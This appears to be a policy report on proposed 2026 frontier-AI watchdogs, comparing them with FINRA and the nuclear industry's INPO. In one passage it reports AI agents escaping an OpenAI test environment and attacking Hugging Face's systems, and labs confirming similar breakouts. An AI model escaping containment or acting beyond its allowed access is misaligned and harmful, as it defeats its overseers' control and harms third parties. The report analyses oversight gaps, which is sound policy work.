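# Proposed industry watchdogs for frontier AI: the operating terms and published rules needed to assess them

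## What an industry watchdog is and why several were proposed in 2026

An industry watchdog is a body that an industry sets up or pays for to write rules for its own firms and check that the firms follow them. Such bodies oversee American stockbrokers and the companies that run the power grid. In 2026 several people proposed a watchdog for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The heads of the three best-known developers, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, had put their views in writing by mid-July. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*, all three wanted someone outside the company to test a frontier model before the public gets it. They disagreed about whether the government should make the final decision.

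Most of these proposals came out before their operating terms did. Operating terms are the written provisions on a body's members, mandate, funding, board, access, decisions and sanctions. Without them, a reader has little more than a name and a statement of intent to assess. Any description of a proposal's status also needs a date, because several of the promised steps are due between December 2026 and early 2027.

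### Four kinds of body

On 15 September 2026 OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a joint body. The Straits Times reported the news under the headline *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), and eNCA under *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026). A standards body and a self-regulator differ in what each can do to a company.

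A standards body only writes requirements, which specify what a developer should test for, how to test for it, and what result counts as a pass. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the US Commerce Department, is one example. Firms don't have to follow its standards unless a law or contract requires it.

An auditor checks whether a firm meets requirements, usually ones that somebody else wrote. An external auditor comes from outside the firm. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, could do this kind of work inside an AI company. An auditor can report a failure, and the report may embarrass the company, but the auditor cannot stop a release. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his essay of June 2026, suggests that the government could authorise and inspect private evaluators. Even then the power to block a model would stay with the government. (Dario Amodei runs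 Anthropic.)

A self-regulatory organisation, or SRO, writes rules, checks compliance and punishes firms that break them. The AI proposals mostly copy FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which does this for American brokers and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Congress has used the same form for futures trading, grid reliability and horse racing. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, identifies the key features: firms must join, the industry pays, and a supervising agency can direct or veto what the body does. The rules bind members with the force of law, and a member can appeal to the supervisor and then to a federal court. The supervising agency is the government backstop, a public authority that can approve, overrule or replace the private body's decisions. An industry can also set up an SRO without a backstop, but that SRO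 can impose only the sanctions its members have agreed to.

A public regulator acts under law, so its authority over firms doesn't depend on their membership. Amodei wants one modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft, with mandatory testing of frontier models and a government power to block or reverse a release. Australia announced a regulator on 10 November 2026, with "significant penalties" for companies that fail to comply. Like industry, it published its plan before the terms. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the announcement came without draft legislation, thresholds or a start date.

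A proposed body's name does not reliably show what kind of body it is. For example, the "Standards Body" that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July would also test models, and might later block failing models from the US market.

Proposals differ on whether one organisation should do all of this. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, proposes separating the writing of safety specifications, the building of test infrastructure and the evaluation of models, with separate funding for each. Industry could pay for the infrastructure, but no AI company money should go towards the specifications. They cite the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Thomas would keep rule-writing and enforcement in one organisation, with one staff to design the tests,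 another to audit the companies, and a majority of independent board members. Both designs are meant to prevent capture, in which a watchdog serves the firms it oversees instead of the public. They disagree about whether separating staff within one organisation can prevent it when those firms supply the money.

### What an outsider needs to know

For any of the four kinds, an outsider needs to find out about eight features.

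- The members are the firms that the body covers, and the terms should say whether a firm can refuse to join or walk out.
- The mandate sets the firms, models and risks that the body deals with and what it may require of a developer.
- The money provisions name who pays, how much, and whether a payer can stop.
- The board takes the final decisions, so it matters who chooses its members and who can remove them.
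- Access means the models, records and staff that the body's people can see without asking the developer's permission each time.
- An incident channel is a fixed route for reporting safety failures, with a recipient, a deadline and a rule on publication.
- Sanctions are the consequences for a firm that breaks the rules, such as a fine, publicity or expulsion.
- Publication covers which rules, findings and decisions the public gets to read.

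A weakness in one of these can undo strength in another. A board of independent experts is little use if the developer decides what they may look at. When Nguyen and colleagues wrote in July, companies gave evaluators access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements, one release at a time. They propose putting multiyear funding and model access into the same agreement, so that a company cannot quietly withdraw either. Sanctions also depend on the terms of membership, because expulsion is not much of a threat to a firm that can leave whenever it likes.

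A watchdog's mandate, which determines the companies it covers, probably matters in practice. Hassabis would classify a model as frontier-class by its scores on a set of benchmarks. Thomas would start with training scale, using a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations, but concedes that this measures size and not capability. The two tests could cover different companies. As Thomas notes, membership determines who bears the costs and votes on the rules, so existing members have a reason to set the criteria in their own favor.

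### Bad, or not yet assessable

Two complaints about the proposed watchdogs sound alike. One is that a body is bad. The other is that nobody outside can tell yet.

A critic who calls a particular watchdog bad needs to point to a specific term. If a charter let any member withhold a model from testing, for example, a reader could see that the body was weak. By contrast, Hassabis writes in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that funding would "likely mostly come from industry". That could describe a body funded by yearly payments that each developer can stop after an unwelcome finding. It could also describe one funded by a levy on computing power, with upper and lower limits fixed by statute, as Thomas recommends. The first would be easy to capture and the second much harder. The sentence does not specify which is meant, so the funding arrangement is "not yet assessable".

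This verdict on the summer proposals was widely shared. In July, Claims Journal (2026) reported on a plan inside the US administration for a FINRA-like body and found it unclear what assessments the plan called for, who would fund the agency and what part the SEC would play. Nguyen and colleagues listed financing, guaranteed access and the classification of sensitive findings as undefined. Although Thomas supports the SRO model, he found that the proposals did not describe who checks compliance, or what happens when a developer contests or violates a decision.

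Some critics objected before any operating terms were published. Fortune (2026) quotes Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who holds that "self-regulation is not viable" and must produce conflicts of interest. Carmi Levy, an independent analyst, called the Hassabis plan a "self-serving roadmap". Henein objects to self-regulation in general, so if he is right, no charter could make an AI watchdog viable, and there would be no need to read one. But a claim that general can be tested against watchdogs in other industries, some of which have operated for decades. It also applies only partly to the Hassabis plan, which includes federal oversight.

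A developer cannot cite a finding of "not yet assessable" as an endorsement. The finding does not prove bad faith either, because a two-month-old plan may have no charter simply because nobody has finished drafting one. Once a body begins to test models or announce results, that no longer excuses the lack of a charter.

### What happened in 2026

The first worry was that models could help attackers. In the spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that frontier models pose serious risks to cybersecurity, and Amodei treats it as the turning point in his June essay. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes the Trump administration's approach to AI regulation before "the Mythos scare" as laissez-faire. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, had already run an article in April proposing a federally supervised self-regulatory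 organization (SRO) and criticizing others for neglecting the design of a regulator.

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June 2026, one day after a White House executive order on advanced AI (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Anthropic and Google published frameworks the same month, and Google's adopted the FINRA structure.

Meanwhile, the government had begun to intervene case by case. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls and forced the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI over GPT-5.6. Informal negotiations had ended both restrictions by the end of July. Axios called this "improvised regulation", and in Thomas's reading neither the developers nor the government thought it was working. These interventions gave the companies a reason besides safety to want a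 fixed procedure. Hassabis published his proposal on 14 July, and three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

The second worry was that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, were doing things nobody had asked them to do. In July, about 1,200 of them escaped a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the end of September, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all confirmed that models had broken out of test environments, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

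These events raised a problem that the summer proposals had only partly addressed. Hassabis's plan centres on pre-release review, in which an outside body tests a model before the public can use it. But according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, roughly 95 percent of the agents in the July incident ran an internal OpenAI research model. A watchdog with access to models only in the last 30 days before release would probably have missed it. Thomas would extend testing to models that developers use only internally, and Nguyen and colleagues also want access to these models.

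On 12 September Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on developers to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him the same day, and Hassabis also supported him. OpenAI's statement about a joint body came three days later. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the three companies meant to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that the labs had first wanted federal oversight.

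President Trump dismissed the warnings as "hoaxes" in mid-September. His administration still drew up a voluntary accord with six companies, and on 3 December it met them to set dates for carrying it out. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that lawmakers elsewhere went further in November, when Australia announced its regulator and California announced proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI labs.

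### The main positions

Under industry-led oversight, developers set up and run a watchdog themselves, with no agency above it. Under industry oversight with a government backstop, which Hassabis and Thomas favour, a private body does the daily work and a public agency can overrule it. Supporters of public regulation want government to set binding rules and enforce them. ARI, an advocacy group, argues that those who might gain from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them. Company-by-company responsibility leaves each developer to police itself, and the accord follows that pattern. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each signatory is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to aim for a board committee to review its compliance by 31 January 2027.

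The four approaches share some supporters. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a public regulator in June, and Anthropic joined the three-company plan in September and also signed the accord. Amodei argues that laws take time and companies should set standards "in parallel with the regulatory route", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These positions are consistent as long as the voluntary body is a temporary measure until laws pass. Senator Bernie Sanders does not trust that it would be, and wants "binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry".

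Smaller firms have a different complaint. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for antitrust exemptions while they lobby for new regulation. Critics therefore fear that a watchdog would be too soft on its members or too hard on other firms, and a captured body could be both. The law firm Holland & Knight also warns that a court could treat a pact among competitors to slow development as an illegal restriction of output. Amodei himself says that some forms of coordination will need government support, which limits what the industry can do alone.

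The choice between an SRO and a direct regulator depends on what Congress is willing to allow. Thomas admits that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency everything an SRO has, including industry funding and freedom from civil-service pay scales. He doubts that it ever would, because good AI engineers earn about $1 million a year and Congress does not write statutes that let civil servants earn that much. But Congress has repeatedly given SROs these freedoms, and his case for an AI watchdog relies heavily on how SROs have worked in finance and energy.

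## FINRA: the financial self-regulator that the AI proposals copy

FINRA, the private non-profit body that regulates American brokers, oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 registered people, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). Nguyen and colleagues note that Hassabis named it as the model for his proposed AI standards body. But FINRA gets most of its power from a federal statute, and the SEC supervises nearly everything it does.

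### Legal basis

Congress created this kind of body in 1938, when it amended the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 to let brokers form associations and register them with the SEC. The National Association of Securities Dealers registered the next year and became FINRA in 2007, when it merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that policed member firms.

The early association had more freedom than FINRA has now. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, experience exposed gaps between what self-regulators did and what the market needed. Congress responded in 1975 by giving the SEC more authority. More rules and disciplinary actions then required federal approval or review, and the SEC could alter a private body's rules, issue its own, and enforce federal law directly. Commentators call this shift of power the "federalization" of self-regulation. A proposal that copies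 FINRA today is therefore copying a system that Congress tightened after about four decades of experience.

Membership in FINRA is compulsory for most brokerage firms. The Exchange Act bars a broker from doing business with the public unless it belongs to a registered association, and for ordinary brokers FINRA is the only one. A firm can argue against a FINRA rule, but it can't resign over it and keep doing business with the public.

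### How a rule takes effect

FINRA's staff draft a rule, often after asking firms and the public for comments, and the board approves it. FINRA then files the draft with the SEC, which publishes it in the Federal Register and invites comments. The SEC can approve the rule only if it is consistent with the Exchange Act. It has 45 days from publication to decide, but can extend this to 90 days, or longer if it opens formal proceedings. FINRA must also file fee changes with the SEC, but these can take effect immediately, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend them.

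A recent rule change on expulsions shows how the process works. FINRA used to be able to expel a firm through a fast-track proceeding before the SEC had reviewed the case. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped it from doing this to Alpine Securities, a broker in Salt Lake City. FINRA then drafted a rule change, citing the ruling as the reason, and submitted it to the SEC as required. As FindKnowDo's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Challenge to FINRA Powers* describes it, the draft delayed such expulsions, and other sanctions with similar effects, until the SEC had finished its review or the firm had waived it. The amended rules are now in force, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*.

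The SEC can also repeal or amend a FINRA rule that is already in force, and outsiders can ask it to. One broker-dealer petitioned the SEC to abolish FINRA's arbitration rules, and the SEC refused. A court of appeals found the SEC's "boilerplate" answer inadequate and told it to explain the refusal better, according to *D.C. Panel Says SEC Must Better Explain Denial Of FINRA Rulemaking Petition* (Mealey's, August 2026).

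### One disciplinary case from start to finish

Eric Smith founded a financial company called CSSC in 1998 and owned most of it. One of its subsidiaries was a FINRA member, but Smith never registered with FINRA himself. InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026) reports that he ran three debt offerings and directed the subsidiary's staff to sell the bonds. The last offering, in 2015, contained false or misleading statements about the company's finances, and four investors put in $130,000.

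A routine FINRA examination and complaints from investors revealed this. The examiners referred the matter to FINRA's enforcement department, which filed a complaint with five charges on 4 August 2017, according to FINRA's (2020) decision on Smith's internal appeal.

The case then went to a hearing panel, which normally has a hearing officer employed by FINRA and two members from the industry. In FINRA's *Department of Enforcement v. CSSC Brokerage Services, Inc. and Eric S. Smith* (2019), the panel found that Smith had knowingly misled investors and had worked as an unregistered broker. It barred him from working with any member firm. Smith appealed to the National Adjudicatory Council, FINRA's internal appeal body, which has members from inside and outside the industry. He lost there on 18 September 2020 and applied the next month for a review outside FINRA (Smith 2020, *Application of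 Eric S. Smith for Review of Disciplinary Action*).

The SEC took almost four years to answer. Its decision of 19 August 2024, *In the Matter of the Application of Eric S. Smith*, upheld the findings, the bar and an order to repay the investors. Smith then went to the federal Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, where he no longer disputed the facts but argued that a private body could not discipline a man who had never joined it. The court rejected this in June 2026, because the statute lets FINRA discipline people "associated with" a member as well as the member itself, and Smith controlled a member firm. An amended opinion left the bar and the $130,000 order in place (Elder, *Sixth Circuit Upholds FINRA Jurisdiction Over Unregistered Broker-Dealer Controllers*). In July the court declined to rehear the case (Bantz, 2026, *6th Circ. Won't Rehear Mark Cuban-Backed FINRA Challenge*).

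Nearly nine years passed between the complaint and the court's ruling. FINRA's two stages took about three of those years, and the SEC's review took longer than that. Frank Black, a broker in North Carolina, had a similar wait. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, an advocacy group that opposes FINRA, counts four years for FINRA to investigate and penalise him, four more for the SEC to decide his appeal, and two for a second round (*NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA's Illegal 'Private' Enforcement Regime*, 2026). Government review can be the slowest part of the system, which would matter a good deal for AI models that developers replace within months.

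The SEC sometimes overrules FINRA. In the SEC's *In the Matter of the Application of Thomas J. Lykos, Jr* (2025), a case about a man who got help on a licensing exam, it set aside some of FINRA's findings and reduced the sanctions. It also sent part of Black's case back to FINRA in December 2023, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of the Application of Southeast Investments, N.C., Inc* (2026).

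FINRA also depends on the SEC to enforce its sanctions in court. If a sanctioned party refuses to comply, only the SEC can go to federal court, according to the Sixth Circuit's opinion in Smith (available on FindLaw). FINRA's own leverage is that a firm or broker who defies it can lose the right to work in the industry.

### Money, staff and board

FINRA reports these figures for 2025:

| Measure | 2025 |
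|---|---|
| Operating revenue, after $150 million in rebates to members | $1,663.0 million |
| – regulatory fees from member firms | $990.9 million (60%) |
| – charges for services such as registration and exams | $386.5 million (23%) |
| – contract work, mostly for exchanges and a shared trading database | $285.6 million (17%) |
| Expenses | $1,715.6 million |
| Fines | $77.6 million |
| Restitution ordered | $17.1 million |
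| Staff at year end | about 3,700 (4,200 a year earlier) |
| Risk-based examinations of member firms | 970 |
| Examinations and investigations for a specific cause | more than 6,500 |
| Individuals barred / suspended | 187 / 235 |
| Firms expelled / suspended | 1 / 4 |

The regulatory fees depend on factors such as a firm's income, trading volume and staff size. Firms don't negotiate their contributions, and losing any one firm would not threaten the budget. Fees average about $310,000 per member, although large firms pay far more than small ones. A frontier AI body with five or six members would be in a much weaker position, because each might supply a fifth of its income.

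FINRA keeps fines out of its operating budget. FINRA (2026) says in its budget summary that it sets no targets for fines and could meet its budget goals without imposing any. The 2025 accounts support this, since operating revenue would have exceeded expenses by about $97 million without the rebates. The board or its finance committee must approve any use of fine money, which is limited to listed purposes. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* lists $62.3 million of eligible spending on capital and one-off projects and $22.6 million on education and training. FINRA also has about $2.3 billion in reserves, mostly from selling its stake in the Nasdaq stock exchange between 2000 and 2006. It could therefore keep operating through a bad year or a dispute with its members for longer than a new body that depends on annual contributions.

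FINRA's *Financial Reports and Policies* projects operating revenue of $1,623.4 million for 2026. FINRA expects its reserves to grow by $165 million that year.

FINRA's by-laws require public governors to outnumber industry governors on the board. The usual board of 22 has eleven public governors, ten industry governors and FINRA's chief executive. Large firms elect three of the ten industry governors, well short of a majority. Small firms elect another three and mid-size firms elect one. The remaining three industry seats represent particular kinds of business, such as firms tied to insurers or investment funds.

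### What an outsider can read

Someone with no connection to FINRA can find most of its operating terms on its website:

- The rulebook and by-laws, along with each rule change that FINRA has filed with the SEC. The SEC also publishes the comments it receives.
- The audited annual financial report, the budget summary and the yearly report on fines.
- Disciplinary decisions, including the panel's reasoning in cases such as Smith's.
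- BrokerCheck, a free database with the registration and disciplinary history of firms and individual brokers.
- Statistics on the whole industry. FINRA's *2026 Industry Snapshot* (2026) includes tables on firms' size, lines of business and finances.
- Rule 4530, which sets out what a firm must report to FINRA and when.

Rule 4530 is the closest thing FINRA has to an incident-reporting system. A firm has 30 calendar days to report events on a fixed list, such as a criminal charge, a regulator's finding against it or a customer complaint alleging theft or forgery. It must also report some violations it finds itself. The 30 days start when the firm knew or should have known of the event, so it can't delay the deadline by not looking. Firms must also send FINRA statistics on written customer complaints every quarter.

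These records let outsiders check FINRA's account of itself and ask about discrepancies. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland does its own count from the monthly disciplinary reports, press releases and databases. For 2025 it found 431 disciplinary actions, down 22 percent from the year before, and $75 million in fines, as ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported. FINRA reported $77.6 million in fines. The gap is much wider for money returned. Eversheds Sutherland found $154 million in fines, restitution and disgorgement (the surrender of improper gains), which leaves $79 million after fines, while FINRA reported $17.1 million in restitution. The two may be counting different things.

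FINRA does not publish its examination reports on individual firms, so an outsider can learn what punishment followed an examination but usually not what examiners found at a firm that was not punished.

### Madoff, Stanford and the limits of a mandate

FINRA's worst failures involved the frauds of Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford, who owned brokerage firms that FINRA and its predecessor had examined for years. Madoff confessed in December 2008 to running a vast Ponzi scheme, in which he paid earlier investors with later investors' money. He had been chairman of Nasdaq when FINRA's predecessor owned it. In February 2009 the SEC accused Stanford of a fraud of about $7 billion, built on certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua.

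FINRA's board appointed a special committee to find out what had gone wrong in the Stanford and Madoff cases, which reported in 2009. The committee harshly criticized FINRA's handling of Stanford. FINRA had received warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005, but staff held back, partly because they doubted that the certificates were securities and therefore within FINRA's authority. FINRA had a better excuse in the Madoff case, because he ran the fraud through his investment advisory business and Congress had given FINRA no authority over investment advisers. Even so, the committee found that examiners had come across facts they should have asked more about.

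FINRA's defenders can point out that the government did no better. The SEC did have authority over investment advisers. Its inspector general found that it had received detailed complaints about Madoff over many years and never properly followed them up. SEC staff in Texas had suspected Stanford since 1997.

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, thinks self-regulatory organisations could be one piece of AI regulation but "never the entire thing". He makes this argument in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), written for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. He accepts a narrow role for these organisations but wants democratic oversight to take the lead. He also warns against locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

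The Madoff and Stanford frauds support Steele on coverage. A private body has a limited mandate, and a fraud can fall just outside it, so somebody else has to be responsible for what the body doesn't cover. Pre-release review of AI models leaves a similar gap for models used only in-house. But the two frauds give little reason to think that public examiners are more alert than private ones, since the SEC had the wider mandate and missed both for years. Steele's position also leaves room for the supervised body that Thomas proposes, although Steele and Thomas would probably disagree about how much of the work to give it. The plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a body without government oversight would satisfy Steele only if there were also a public regulator.

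### Industry influence

The complaint that FINRA is captured by its member firms starts from FINRA's description of itself. Member firms sit on its board and advisory committees, and their representatives can help judge disciplinary cases. FINRA presents this as a source of expertise. A critic could add that in 2025 the board returned $150 million to members while the staff shrank by about 12 percent and disciplinary actions fell by more than a fifth.

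That suggests capture but doesn't establish it. Eversheds Sutherland found that the total value of sanctions rose by 77 percent in the same year. FINRA attributes the smaller staff mainly to a voluntary buyout and a reorganisation meant to improve efficiency. It also aims to break even over time, which is a reason to return a surplus. According to Morgan Lewis' *Securities Enforcement Roundup June 2026* (2026), an outside review of FINRA's enforcement programme in 2026 recommended changes to governance, transparency, consistency and efficiency, which the law firm describes as "process-focused". It is hard to tell from totals whether FINRA goes easy on its members, because fewer cases could mean weaker enforcement or fewer violations.

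Other critics think FINRA is too powerful. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) cites an earlier Examiner article that called self-regulatory organisations an "administrative state inside the administrative state" and argued for abolishing them. The 2026 article argues that the model may suit AI anyway, because frontier AI moves faster than ordinary federal rulemaking.

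### The constitutional challenge

Alpine Securities has brought the best-known legal challenge to FINRA. In 2019 FINRA accused the firm of charging unreasonable fees, trading without authorisation and misusing customers' assets. In March 2022 a hearing panel found against Alpine, ordered it to pay more than $2.3 million in restitution and stop the conduct, and expelled it. Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling Continued Challenges to FINRA Authority* explains that Alpine's appeal within FINRA suspended the expulsion but not the order to stop. In April 2023 FINRA alleged more than 35,000 violations of that order and began the fast-track expulsion that the appeals court later halted.

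Alpine had already sued, in October 2022. It argued that FINRA exercises government power, so the president should appoint its officers and the Senate confirm them. It also relied on the private nondelegation doctrine, under which Congress may not give government power to a private body unless a public agency keeps control. FINRA responds that it is a private organisation and that the SEC does keep control.

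In November 2024 the appeals court ruled, by two votes to one, only on expulsion without SEC review. It found Alpine likely to succeed in arguing that such an expulsion broke the private nondelegation doctrine. Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024) reports that the court also found Alpine would suffer irreparable harm if FINRA expelled it before SEC review. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025. In 2026 District Judge Beryl Howell dismissed Alpine's whole complaint, ruling for FINRA on seven counts and finding that she had no jurisdiction over the eighth. In her view FINRA is a private entity that is "subordinate to the SEC", and many of its actions have no legal effect until the SEC approves them. AltsWire reported the day after the ruling that Alpine had not yet appealed.

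Alpine's defeat leaves the question open for others. In July 2026, the New Civil Liberties Alliance argued in support of Frank Black that the SEC supervises FINRA's rules but hardly ever its investigations. The group says that in most cases the SEC's commissioners don't know what FINRA is investigating. It has asked the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit to cancel the sanctions against Black. Howell was satisfied that the SEC can correct FINRA afterward, but the Alliance wants the SEC to supervise FINRA while a case is under way.

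A second legal argument against FINRA concerns the right to a jury trial. In *Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people accused of fraud by the SEC have this right when the agency seeks civil penalties. The Sixth Circuit said that Smith "may well have been entitled" to a jury trial too, but it did not decide the question because he had raised it too late. In October, the Supreme Court received a petition challenging FINRA's power to impose fines in-house. According to *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement* (Corso, 2026), the petitioner argues that it was "futile" to take constitutional arguments to the SEC first.

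A supervised AI body would face the same arguments. Closer supervision by its agency would make it easier to defend in court, but supervision takes time, and speed is one of the main reasons for wanting a private body. A voluntary AI body with no delegated power would largely avoid the constitutional problem, but it could not compel anyone to comply.

### What a voluntary AI body would lack

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that coordinates risk management, had no statutory authority, compulsory membership or government oversight when Lawfare described it in April. xAI was the only major frontier developer that had not joined, a choice that a broker of similar importance would not have with FINRA.

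Much of FINRA's power depends on compulsory membership. Its fees are hard to refuse because firms have to be members, and its bars and expulsions are serious penalties because the industry is closed to anyone outside it. FINRA could discipline Smith, who had never agreed to its rules, only because the statute extends to people who control a member. A voluntary AI body could bind the companies that signed its contract, but not a parent company or owner that had not signed.

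The SEC's role also comes from statute. A voluntary body could publish draft standards and invite comments, but no agency would have to approve them, and nobody could ask an agency to remove them. A developer that objected to a decision could appeal only as the body's charter allowed. If the contract allowed penalties, the body could sue a developer that refused to pay one for breach of contract, but no public agency would enforce the decision. A private agreement between AI companies would also start without two legal protections that FINRA has. Courts have given FINRA immunity from damages claims over its regulatory work, and SEC supervision gives securities self-regulators some protection from antitrust law.

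Much of what makes FINRA easy to assess doesn't require an act of Congress, though. An AI body could publish its by-laws, audited accounts and decisions from its first day, give independent members a majority on its board, and keep fines out of its operating budget. Its members could agree by contract to report listed incidents within 30 days.

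## Nuclear power and chemicals: self-regulation with and without sanctions

FINRA can punish brokers because a statute makes them join. Two other American industries set up watchdogs without such a statute, each after an accident that hurt the whole industry's reputation. Nuclear utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, the year a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The chemical industry launched Responsible Care in 1989, five years after gas leaking from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. INPO is credited with making American reactors much safer. Responsible Care, in its first decade, seems not to have reduced its members' pollution and may have increased it.

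The two cases complicate the view that a watchdog must publish its findings. INPO keeps its evaluations of individual nuclear plants secret, while chemical plants above a certain size had to report their toxic emissions to a federal database that anyone could search.

### What INPO does at a plant

A presidential commission investigated the accident at Three Mile Island and concluded that obeying the government's rules was not enough. It told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by Congress's auditors. The utilities founded the institute (INPO) in response.

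Every company that runs a nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) from the start, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). INPO had 27 members in 2007. Each member pays dues based on its number of sites and reactors, and these dues covered most of an $81.6 million budget. The board consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents of member utilities, and outsiders sat only on an advisory council. On paper, INPO looks highly vulnerable to capture by the industry, more so than the brokerage regulator FINRA, where public governors outnumber industry governors on the board.

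INPO and the industry jointly write performance objectives, which they set above the legal minimum. A team visits each plant to assess how far it meets them, about once every 17 months at the time of GAO's review. The team combines INPO staff with experienced people on loan from other utilities. Utilities lent more than 600 people for short assignments in 2006. After the visit, INPO gives the utility a written report and a numerical rating of the plant's overall performance. The evaluators also discuss the results with the utility's chief executive, including whether managers and staff put safety first. A chief executive can't easily dismiss a poor rating as the work of people who don't understand reactors, because some of the evaluators work at similar plants.

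INPO expects members to fix the problems it finds, and it checks that they have. If a utility won't act on a serious problem, INPO's chief executive takes it up with the utility's chief executive and then, if necessary, with the utility's board of directors. The last step is suspension from INPO, which had never been needed as of 2007.

The institute also collects reports of equipment failures and other events from all its members. When a problem at one plant could happen elsewhere, the institute warns the others.

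### The insurer and the regulator

Members may not share INPO's reports with anyone outside the company, but two organisations with power over the utilities can see them.

One is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), through which the utilities insure one another. Its members have instructed INPO to let NEIL read their evaluation reports at INPO's office, and NEIL looks for anything that might affect whether it can insure a plant. INPO warns that suspension would limit a utility's ability to get insurance and so significantly affect its continued operation. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that insurers use INPO's practices as a key reference when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what premium. A utility that ignores INPO can therefore lose money even if the public never hears about it.

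The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, has more limited access to INPO's reports. Under procedures it revised in 1990, its inspectors at each site had to read INPO's report, record that they had done so, and compare it with their own findings. They also had to make sure that the utility had told the NRC about every significant safety issue in the report. They could not keep a copy or use the report as grounds for regulatory action. If INPO learns of a defect that federal rules require someone to report, and the utility has not reported it, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out.

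King and Lenox (2000) recount in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO has twice gone further and shown its own assessment to the NRC. The NRC could then inspect for itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, who wrote the main history of INPO, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Every utility knew that the NRC had the legal power over it that INPO lacked.

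### How strong the evidence for INPO is

*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) draws on well over a hundred interviews. It describes an appalling state of safety before Three Mile Island and presents INPO as a powerful force for change afterwards. The title refers to the utilities, which all risked losing public support if any one plant had an accident, so each had a reason to care how the others ran their reactors.

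According to INPO's own figures, a typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63 percent of its potential power and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. INPO also reports that by 2007 median output was above 91 percent, most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year, and workers' collective radiation dose and the industrial accident rate had both fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Camacho in April 2026 that INPO's assessments were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

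This evidence doesn't show how much of the improvement INPO caused. All the operators joined at once, so there are no American plants outside INPO for comparison. The NRC was also changing, and after the accident it set up a task force to rethink basic safety policy, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, gives the utilities most of the credit in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) and lists NEIL among the other bodies that helped.

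Utilities also had a commercial reason to improve. Place puts the cost of recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown at roughly $10 million, so a company that cared only about profit would still want fewer shutdowns.

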